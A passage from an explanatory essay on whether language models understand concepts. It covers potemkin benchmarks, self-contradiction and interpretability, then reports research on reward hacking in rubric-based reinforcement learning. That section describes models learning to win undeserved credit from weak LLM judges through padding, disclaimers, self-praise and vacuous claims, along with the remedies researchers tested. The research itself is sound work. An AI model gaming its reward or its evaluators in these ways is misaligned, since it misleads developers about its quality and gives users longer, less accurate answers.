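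If so, the benchmark doesn't show that the models' misunderstandings differ from human ones. Mancoridis and colleagues write that GPT-4o's three answers about rhyme are "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". That is believable for rhyme, since hardly anyone who can hear that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme would pair them, but much less so for Nash equilibria. Even with this objection, definitions are still a poor test of models, and they are a poor test of students too.

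People can also use a concept that they cannot explain. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) describes a writer who has reported that something keeps happening but has not established why. If a revision wrongly casts doubt on whether it happens, she may notice and restore the original meaning without being able to explain in general terms how knowing that something happens differs from knowing why. Her correction shows some grasp of the difference, whereas repeating an AI system's explanation would not. A test based on definitions would fail her but pass someone who had memorised that explanation.

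Mancoridis and colleagues accept that an examiner might want more than a definition, so they simulated a stricter keystone that required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. A model then had to answer ten more questions about using the concept. They report that success rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added classifications, which they consider a modest gain. The gain looks larger given that success meant getting all ten questions right. If each answer were independent and equally likely to be right, 0.19 would correspond to about 85% accuracy per question and 0.40 to about 91%, so requiring the four classifications would have removed around 40% of the errors.

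The benchmark can't show how strong the evidence from a correct definition is either. That would require comparing concepts that a model defined correctly with those it got wrong, and only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong. But a test that nearly every model passes on nearly every concept can't be used to identify the concepts that a model will misuse.

### Models that disagree with themselves

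A model that misuses a concept might have a mistaken but stable idea of it, like someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by asking nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an example. If a model's idea is stable, its answers should match what it was trying to write, even if the idea is wrong.

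Overall, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues double this rate to get an incoherence score of 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

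This result does not fit the theory well. The theory assigns each model a single interpretation f, which returns one verdict for each text. GPT-4o offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out" in one query and rejected it in another, so no single f describes its answers.

The researchers then used self-disagreement to look for potemkins in any subject. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Whenever a model answered a conceptual question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error and graded that. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, which doubles to a score of 0.62.

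Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. If a model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and they count both as misunderstanding. In their example, Claude works out how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers that they are third cousins, then marks the answer wrong. The method misses every case in which a model marks its own wrong answer correct.

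But a wrong grade doesn't always come from misunderstanding the concept, because planting and finding subtle errors are separate skills. The model may have failed to plant an error when told to, or miscounted a generation. This may be why o3-mini, which almost never contradicted itself about examples, scored 0.66 here, higher than GPT-4o's 0.46.

A follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), reports 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 when they judged their own examples and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. The average, 0.78, matches the 2025 experiment's result on the same scale, although the models and concepts were different.

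In one of the harder tests, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then tried to answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, which could easily be chance. But the model may have done the rewriting badly. If it left a correct option in, it was right to choose that option afterwards.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found signs that a model's consistency with itself can conflict with its accuracy. They compared how consistent each of ten models was with how often it repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even when their scores on a medical exam were equal. The evidence is thin, since there were only ten models and much of the link came from a single test. Within any one model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. A model that approves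 of nearly everything would look consistent and would also approve mistakes, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

### The generative AI paradox

In an earlier experiment, *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) compared how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human volunteers could write answers and choose the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models wrote better answers than people but was worse at choosing the right one. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people remained accurate.

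The models also had trouble with questions about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people could answer such questions about their own stories.

These results seem to be the opposite of the potemkin results, in which models explained concepts well but had trouble producing examples. But models also write the definitions. West and colleagues suggest that models learn to reproduce expert writing directly, so they can do so without necessarily understanding it. That would explain why a model can give a textbook definition of a haiku, which its training data must contain many times, and still fail to complete an unfamiliar haiku.

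Across the tasks, skill at choosing answers was more closely linked to skill at writing them in people than in GPT-4. For anyone grading explanations, good writing is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities when it comes from GPT-4 than when it comes from a person. Readers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones because GPT-4's were longer and more elegant.

### The gap in newer models

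Researchers have since found gaps between knowing something and using it in newer models, though with different tasks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour but still predict that she will put it back. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model identified what characters knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but it was right only 27.5% of the time when asked to predict or judge their behaviour. Across the models tested, the gap ranged from 21 to about 72 percentage points.

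Some of these failures went away when the researchers added help to the prompt or trained the model further. The improvement from prompting is more informative than the improvement from training, because a prompt doesn't change the model itself. It shows that, at least some of the time, the model already had the ability and didn't use it.

In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), agents had to discover how signals behave in the game Minecraft and then build working circuits. After researchers gave them hints and other help, a gap of 36% remained for Gemini 3 Pro and 57% for the older Qwen2.5-72B. The remaining failures also involved spatial reasoning, writing code and keeping track of a long task, so they don't all show a poor grasp of circuits.

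Newer models can also have trouble with definitions themselves. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping some words. All five models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were much better at spotting false definitions than at accepting true ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most of the models looked for faults and sometimes invented them, while Opus 4.6 tended to identify problems and accept the definition anyway.

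Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, but other kinds of machine-learning program have hyperparameters too. If a model rejected the definition for this reason, judging it by the standard would underestimate its knowledge of the concept.

### Do current models understand?

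Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a distinction between two kinds of account. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands if it performs well enough. Accounts based on internal models also require it to represent the world in a suitable way, so a machine could understand by the first standard but not the second.

If understanding is the ability to use an idea correctly in new cases, success on new problems is the most direct evidence of it. By late 2026 AI systems had produced machine-checked proofs of mathematical statements that had been open for decades. The systems could not have memorised those proofs, because no one had written them down, and finding them required using the concepts involved. A 2024 model's misplaced rhyme is a poor reason to deny that these systems have any understanding of those concepts.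 But their success in mathematics is only weak evidence of whether they can recognise a sunk cost.

Research on what happens inside models provides other evidence that they do more than repeat text. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms and had to suggest what else to ask her about. It proposed visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but researchers found internal activity that represented it. When they suppressed that activity, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits its other candidate diagnosis. The model had therefore used a diagnosis to choose its original question.

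A 2026 study found that a Llama model uses the same 28 neurons to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 to 6, the number for June, and then converts 14 to February. It would not need to add if it were recalling the answer from a memorised list of months.

Queloz and Beckmann think "potemkin" is the wrong name for GPT-4o's trouble with rhyme, since a Potemkin village is only a facade, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and detect a false rhyme. They argue that a language model contains many mechanisms that work in parallel and can compete, so the ones that explain a rule may have little influence on the ones that write a poem. They call this kind of understanding "polyphonic". A model may therefore fail at a task even though it contains a sound mechanism for doing it. That mechanism may stay inactive, start from a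 misreading of the case, be overridden by a less reliable one, or have too little computation to finish. In one study of balancing brackets, researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms and accuracy rose from about zero to almost 100%.

This account fits the theory-of-mind results well, but nobody has looked inside GPT-4o to see which of these things happened with the poem. The account also makes success harder to interpret. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small model that reliably judged whether film reviews were positive, partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative ones. When researchers swapped in the name of an actor with the opposite record, the model's judgment often flipped.

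GPT-4o's explanation of rhyme is a poor guide to what it will write, whether one calls its grasp of rhyme a façade or polyphonic understanding. But the two descriptions suggest different remedies. If the model has no understanding behind its explanation, the developer has to teach it the concept. If a worse mechanism is overriding a sound one, a better prompt or more time to reason may be enough.

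## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

Developers who want to train a model to explain things better need a way to score its explanations. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the final answer. Software can't check whether medical advice suits a patient or whether an account of a chemical reaction makes sense, so developers have turned to rubrics. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge model scores them against a rubric, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

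### From a rubric to a training signal

Each training question has its own rubric, often written by another language model. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric with 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some criteria ask for facts a parent would want to know, such as that the injury is most common between the ages of 1 and 4. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Another requires the answer to use each of two medical names for the condition at least twice, although a different criterion asks for a brief answer.

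Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge decides, yes or no, whether each answer meets each criterion.
3. The training program adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total weight. The result is the answer's reward.
4. The program compares each reward with the average for that group of answers. It then adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

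In symbols, if criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *gᵢ* is 1 when the judge says yes and 0 when it says no, then

reward = (*w*₁*g*₁ + … + *wₖgₖ*) / (*w*₁ + … + *wₖ*).

With criteria worth 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the ones worth 5 and 2 gets a reward of 0.7. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

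An answer only has to score higher than the other answers in its group. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the rubric on that question. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a run in which, after 600 steps, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of the questions.

Students can read the criteria and write to meet them. The model doesn't see the rubric during training, but over thousands of questions the rewards push it towards whatever the judge accepts. Reward hacking occurs when this training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

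### Training against a weak judge

Reward hacking here could come from a judge that misapplies the rubric or from a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap but makes many mistakes. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but had no influence on the training.

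On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it erred mostly by giving credit wrongly. In science it did so on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly refused credit on 4.4%.

When grading goes wrong, being too generous is worse for training than being too strict. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) explains that denying credit to a good answer can slow learning, but crediting a bad one can reinforce the failure. Training also makes generous mistakes more common, because an answer that happens to trigger one scores above its group and the model then produces more like it.

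With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores rose much less and levelled off. To see how much of the apparent progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts every 25 steps on 300 test questions. Their exploitation rate is

exploitation rate = Σ *wNJ* / Σ *wN*,

where the sums run over all criteria for all the questions. *N* is 1 if the judge credits a criterion that it didn't credit at the previous check, and *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject that credit. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

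| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things the panel agreed the answers hadn't done. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise.

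The rate can rise even if the number of false credits doesn't. Once the model has made most of its real improvements, mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. A criterion also counts as new each time the judge credits it again after dropping it. But the strong judge's runs had no upward trend, and a separate test suggests that the weak judge did harm the model. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, which doesn't match their own scores.) The model trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

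### How judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the panel had unanimously rejected and sorted them into three kinds of error. The polished answer about confidence intervals could earn undeserved credit through any of them:

| Kind of error | Share of cases | Possible criterion | Why the judge wrongly says yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Says that the standard error falls, and that four times the sample halves it | The answer says that it falls, and the judge overlooks the missing half |
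| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Says that chance errors cancel | The answer says that variability falls, and the judge supplies the reason |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | Says that the researcher must pick people independently | The answer calls the sample "representative", which is a related but different idea |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions in each category were nearly the same. These proportions are approximate because language models described and sorted the errors, and some could fit more than one category.

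Stronger judges make similar mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a report that had to keep to the years 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the report credit for stating that period and missed the older evidence it used. Judges can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no credit to an answer that described GitHub's filters for public code, because it didn't explicitly call them a necessary precaution.

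In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's weaknesses caused a change in the answers, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a weakness on purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on its normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, blessings, self-praise or a set format. They tried each feature on two sets of questions. In six of the eight runs, the model adopted the feature, and its normal score levelled off or fell while the total kept rising.

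This happened as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. The model adopted features sooner if they already tended to appear in its better answers. Self-praise was more common in its worse answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to adopt it in both sets. After training on health questions with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training. Real judges' biases may be weaker than a bonus of 0.5, and they come mixed together, so these runs show that a bias can cause reward hacking but not how much damage it usually does.

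### A warning from the model's own probabilities

A panel of three expensive models is impractical for many developers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the model in training. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each test question, and calculate how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric in front of it:

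gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

The gap is normally negative because the model wrote the answers while it could see the rubric. At −0.3, for instance, each token (a word or part of a word) is on average about 1.35 times as probable with the rubric as without it. As the gap approaches zero, what the model writes without the rubric becomes closer to what it would write with it.

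In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the point where those scores peaked. A developer could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop training. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until about the end, even after the panel's scores had peaked.

The check works because the model was already good at following a rubric it could see. Before training, it scored 0.75 on the medical questions by the panel's standard when the criteria were in its prompt, and 0.25 when they weren't. Training with the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38. The model could evidently do much of what the rubrics required from the start.

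But if the rubric is a poor guide to quality, a closing gap only means that the model is learning to follow the rubric. The gap kept closing throughout the medical run with the strong judge, even as the answers got worse in other ways.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model from that run with the original on 500 medical questions. Judging by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

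| | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had become almost three times as long, and the number of false claims had risen with the number of claims. The rubrics encouraged this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways it might mislead. Disclaimer criteria were especially easy to meet, because a model can satisfy most of them by adding a sentence telling people to see a doctor. The share of these criteria that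 the answers met, by weight, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

The judges who didn't see the rubric weren't quite neutral. They were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it made them harsher on long answers than an ordinary reader might be. On HealthBench's questions, the same comparison showed a much smaller drop in overall quality of 0.24 points.

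Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with more balanced rubrics, so their evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how the criteria are added up. Its experiments test Qwen3-4B, another small model, on health questions. They measure coverage, the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each question, and appropriateness, the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. After ordinary rubric training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

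In one example, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replies with about 10,900 characters and fails both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training the model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had the judge score them again. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase moved it.

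They then grouped related criteria without changing the wording, and gave an answer credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. Appropriateness after training was 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter while still summing the criteria recovered almost none of it, with appropriateness at 27.1.

Grouping can help with the statistics rubric, under which the polished answer beat the blunt one by 7 marks to 6. If the examiner puts "connects sample size to the interval's width" and "explains why larger samples vary less" in one group worth 5, the polished answer fails the group and drops to 5, while the blunt one still gets 6. But the choice of groups matters. If the examiner instead grouped technical terms with the explanation, both answers would fail that group and the polished one would win by 4 to 3.

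Adding up scores can't be the whole problem either. In another version, the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, so that doing well on one couldn't make up for doing badly on another, and appropriateness still fell to 36.9. That is consistent with the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues favour, that rubrics leave out too much of what makes an answer bad.

### Credit for nothing

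In an extreme form of these judging errors, the judge credits an answer that contains none of what the criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this vacuous credit. In its example, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to go for check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions and doesn't ask for the location, but the judge credits the criterion anyway.

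Fan and Yoon tested how much such awards depend on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each. One copy lost everything that met the criterion but kept the general remarks. The other lost general remarks but kept the required content. Two judges then graded the copies:

| Judge | Awards that survived deletion of the required content | Awards that survived deletion of general remarks |
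| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Almost any edit lowers an answer's credit, so the effect of removing the substance has to be compared with the effect of removing the padding. Credit from GPT-4o-mini fell only 11 percentage points more when the substance was removed than when the padding was. For GPT-5.4-mini the difference was 25 points, but it still gave credit to most of the answers that had lost their substance.

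These figures measure how poorly the judges notice when required content is missing. They don't mean that 82% or 70% of all credit in training is vacuous, because most of the original answers may have contained the content and deserved their credit. The test also relies on GPT-5.5 to delete everything relevant. If the model left a hint behind, some of the credit that survived the deletion was more reasonable than it looks.

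A single vacuous award can reverse what the model learns from an answer. Suppose four answers to one question get rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.525, so the third answer has an advantage of about +0.78, and training makes answers like it more likely. If 0.2 of its reward was vacuous, its reward should have been 0.4, which lowers the average to 0.475. Its advantage would then be about −0.78, and training would make answers like it less likely.

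The mistake also affects the second answer. Its reward of 0.5 was correct, but it is below the average inflated by the false credit and above the corrected one, so training discourages an answer it should have encouraged. Such reversals are most likely when the rewards in a group are close together.

### Remedies for judging errors

Fan and Yoon's main remedy asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion. Satisfaction is whether the answer meets the requirement, coverage is whether the required information or action is there at all, and support is whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The criterion earns the lowest of the three:

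credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

If the model never asks where the patient lives, coverage should be 0, so the credit is 0 regardless of the satisfaction score. An answer that gives the wrong sample size for a study has coverage but fails on satisfaction. The rule helps only if the judge scores coverage accurately, and the same judge gives all three scores. When Fan and Yoon removed these checks and a related cap on unsupported claims, results fell by 1.22 points on HealthBench's hardest questions and by 2.59 points on questions about dental X-rays.

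*OPD Before RL* uses a similar safeguard when it regrades answers that claim to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The judge must quote supporting text for each content criterion it credits. For criteria with a definite answer, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) replaces the judge's opinion with a program that extracts the relevant part of the response and compares it with a known target. That can't be done for a criterion such as "explains why larger samples vary less".

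Another part of Fan and Yoon's method comes close to asking what-if questions. They pair each training question with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as a patient's age from 40 to 60. Each version has a rubric for its own facts, and the program compares the answers to both versions in one group. Generic advice that ignores age should then miss the criteria that depend on it. The idea is promising, but Fan and Yoon kept the paired questions in every version of the method they tested, so the effect of the pairing alone is unknown.

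Their full method also rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to those the model keeps failing. It beat ordinary rubric training by 2.46 to 3.19 points on HealthBench's hardest questions. A new model trained with the finished rubric improved on the untrained model by only 5% as much as the full method did on those questions, and 21% as much on the dental ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

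### Leaving criteria out at random

Rubric Dropout, the method of Yang, Guo and colleagues, makes shortcuts less reliable without changing the judge. At each training step, it drops a random share of the rubric's criteria. It drops the same ones for every answer in a group so that the comparison stays fair. A model that opens every answer with a tidy list then gets no credit for the list whenever the organisation criterion is dropped.

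The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and evaluated them with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When no criteria were omitted in training, GPT-4o-mini credited the largest model with 89.5% of the criteria on science questions at step 600, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 credited it with 46.0%. Omitting 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3 points on health questions and 7 on science questions, though one small model did not improve on health questions when half were omitted.

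Omitting half the criteria slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On the science questions, the largest model's score peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric and averaged 50.4 late in training. With half the criteria omitted, it peaked at 69.8 and averaged 57.4 late in training. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would therefore have given a better model than running the other version to the end. To do that, a developer needs a way to recognise the peak, such as occasional grading by a stronger judge or the self-internalization gap.

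Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If two criteria test the same thing and the program drops each half the time, both are missing only a quarter of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues so grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped them together, which raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The opposite approach, giving extra weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, did worse than using the unmodified rubric. It may have given the most weight to the criteria that the model was already learning to exploit.

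### Repairing the rubric before training

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns Sadler's test for a good list of criteria into a procedure. One model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks. If a second model confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, another model revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and the process repeats.

In the simplest example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer correctly names Paris but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the city. The repaired rubric also checks the continent, which catches this error, but a model could make others that no criterion covers.

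The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model had written in one go favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The improvement didn't come from adding many criteria, since the average rubric on one set of questions grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. Writing the bad answers also mattered, because asking a model just to describe possible flaws raised accuracy only to 71.7%.

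Better rubrics produced better models as well. Before training, the smallest model the researchers trained had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.6% against a reference model. Training with the plain rubrics raised this to 18.2%, and training with the repaired ones raised it to 24.3%. Giving the rubric writer a reference answer may help too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which rubrics written with a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 35.9, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one.

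The gains from the different remedies come from different models, judges and tests, so they don't give a ranking:

| Remedy | Compared with | Measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest of three scores | The same method without evidence checks | 1.22 points on health, 2.59 on dental X-rays |
| Paired questions with one fact changed | Nothing | Not measured separately |
| Grouping criteria word for word | Adding them up | 8.9 points of appropriateness |
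| Omitting criteria at random | The full rubric, late in training | Up to 3 points on health, 7 on science |
| Attacking and repairing the rubric | Rubrics written in one go | 7.0 points in picking the better answer |

The fixes also address different faults. Better evidence checks won't lead to a lower score for a long, rambling answer if no criterion mentions length, and a complete rubric is of little use if the judge wrongly marks its criteria as met. Developers could combine several fixes, but it isn't clear whether the gains would be cumulative.

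### The reference judges are models too

Most of these results depend on the assumption that when a stronger model disagrees with a weaker one, the stronger model is right. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this by comparing their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. Their score, from 0 to 100, gives equal weight to the criteria the experts passed and the ones they failed. On the medical answers, the panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

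The panel was therefore clearly better than the weak judge, but hardly better than the strong one. Some of its rejections in the strong judge's medical run, which covered between 15% and 21% of new credit, may have been the panel's own mistakes. Requiring all three members to agree makes the measure cautious, but three models can make the same mistake. The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained to exploit these judges.

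Judging without a rubric is even less settled. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared answers from before and after ordinary rubric training. In medicine, both usually preferred the answers from before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of cases and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in only 1.2% of cases and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%, so a researcher using just one of these judges would have reported either a great success or a serious failure.

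Replacing the panel with people would solve only part of the problem, since training can also make wrong answers more convincing to human readers. Tests with fixed answers don't need judges. On PubMedQA, where the model reads the abstract of a medical study and answers a question about it with yes, no or maybe, Fan and Yoon's method beat ordinary rubric training by 6.0 to 20.4 points. This makes it less likely that their gains elsewhere came only from satisfying a judge, but a correct answer gives no evidence about the quality of the accompanying explanation.

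## Which tests separate understanding from imitation?

A marker with a rubric can only score what is already in the answer, but an examiner can ask further questions. Some questions are much harder than others to answer from memory, and physics teachers have been collecting the harder ones since the 1980s.

### Questions built from known mistakes

David Hestenes, a physicist at Arizona State University, suspected that students were learning to solve exam problems without understanding the ideas behind them. APM Reports (2014) describes how he and a graduate student, Ibrahim Halloun, wrote a multiple-choice test to find out. It became the Force Concept Inventory, which requires no calculation. In the first question, someone drops two balls of the same size from a roof at the same time, and one is twice as heavy as the other. They land at about the same time, but many people expect the heavy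 one to fall twice as fast. The wrong options come from mistakes that students really make, so students with a common misconception will usually find it among the answers.

Eric Mazur, who taught introductory physics at Harvard, read about the test's early results. Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques* describes students who could recite Newton's third law and use it in calculations, but insisted that a heavy truck exerts a larger force on a light car than the car exerts on the truck, when the forces are equal. When Mazur gave the test to his own class, one student asked whether to answer "according to what you taught me, or how I usually think".

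Mazur later put two questions about electric circuits on the same exam. In one, students had to calculate currents by setting up and solving two equations. In the other, they had to say what happens when someone closes a switch that lets the current bypass one of three light bulbs. The battery then delivers more current, but over 40% of the students thought it would deliver the same amount. About half the class did roughly equally well on both questions, 39% did much worse on the bulb question, and only 9% did much worse on the calculation. In *Peer Instruction*, Mazur (1999) concluded that better understanding leads to better problem solving, but that good problem solving doesn't always indicate understanding.

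Mazur's lectures hadn't helped much. In 2001 he and Catherine Crouch reported that his students averaged 78% on the inventory after the 1990 course, compared with about 70% for students just starting the course. He then replaced much of the lecturing with short conceptual questions for students to discuss with each other. In 1997 the average rose from 67% at the start of the course to 92% at the end.

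The inventory's main weakness is that it is a fixed list of questions. Mazur's teaching manual prints it with an answer key, and anyone who memorises the key will get full marks. The inventory also detects only mistakes that its designers knew about. The student's question to Mazur suggests that some students keep both the taught answer and their own intuition, so a correct reply may only mean that they recognised which one the examiner wanted.

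### Sorting problems and meeting new cases

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser tested understanding by having people sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. The participants were eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. The undergraduates tended to group problems that looked alike, such as those with springs or those with inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by principle, so a spring problem and an inclined plane problem could go together under conservation of energy. Both groups made about eight or nine piles, so the doctoral students weren't simply using broader categories.

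Chi and her colleagues then wrote problems whose appearance and principle didn't match. In two of them, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. The first requires finding the tension in the rope, which calls for Newton's second law. The second requires finding the man's speed when he lands, which is easiest to work out from conservation of energy. Someone who sorts by appearance will group the two together.

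An examiner in the statistics course could do the same with four cases:

- A pollster asks 400 randomly chosen voters instead of 100.
- A pollster asks 400 readers of one newspaper instead of 100.
- A clerk weighs a parcel four times on a scale whose readings jump about, and takes the average.
- A clerk weighs a parcel four times on a scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy, and takes the average.

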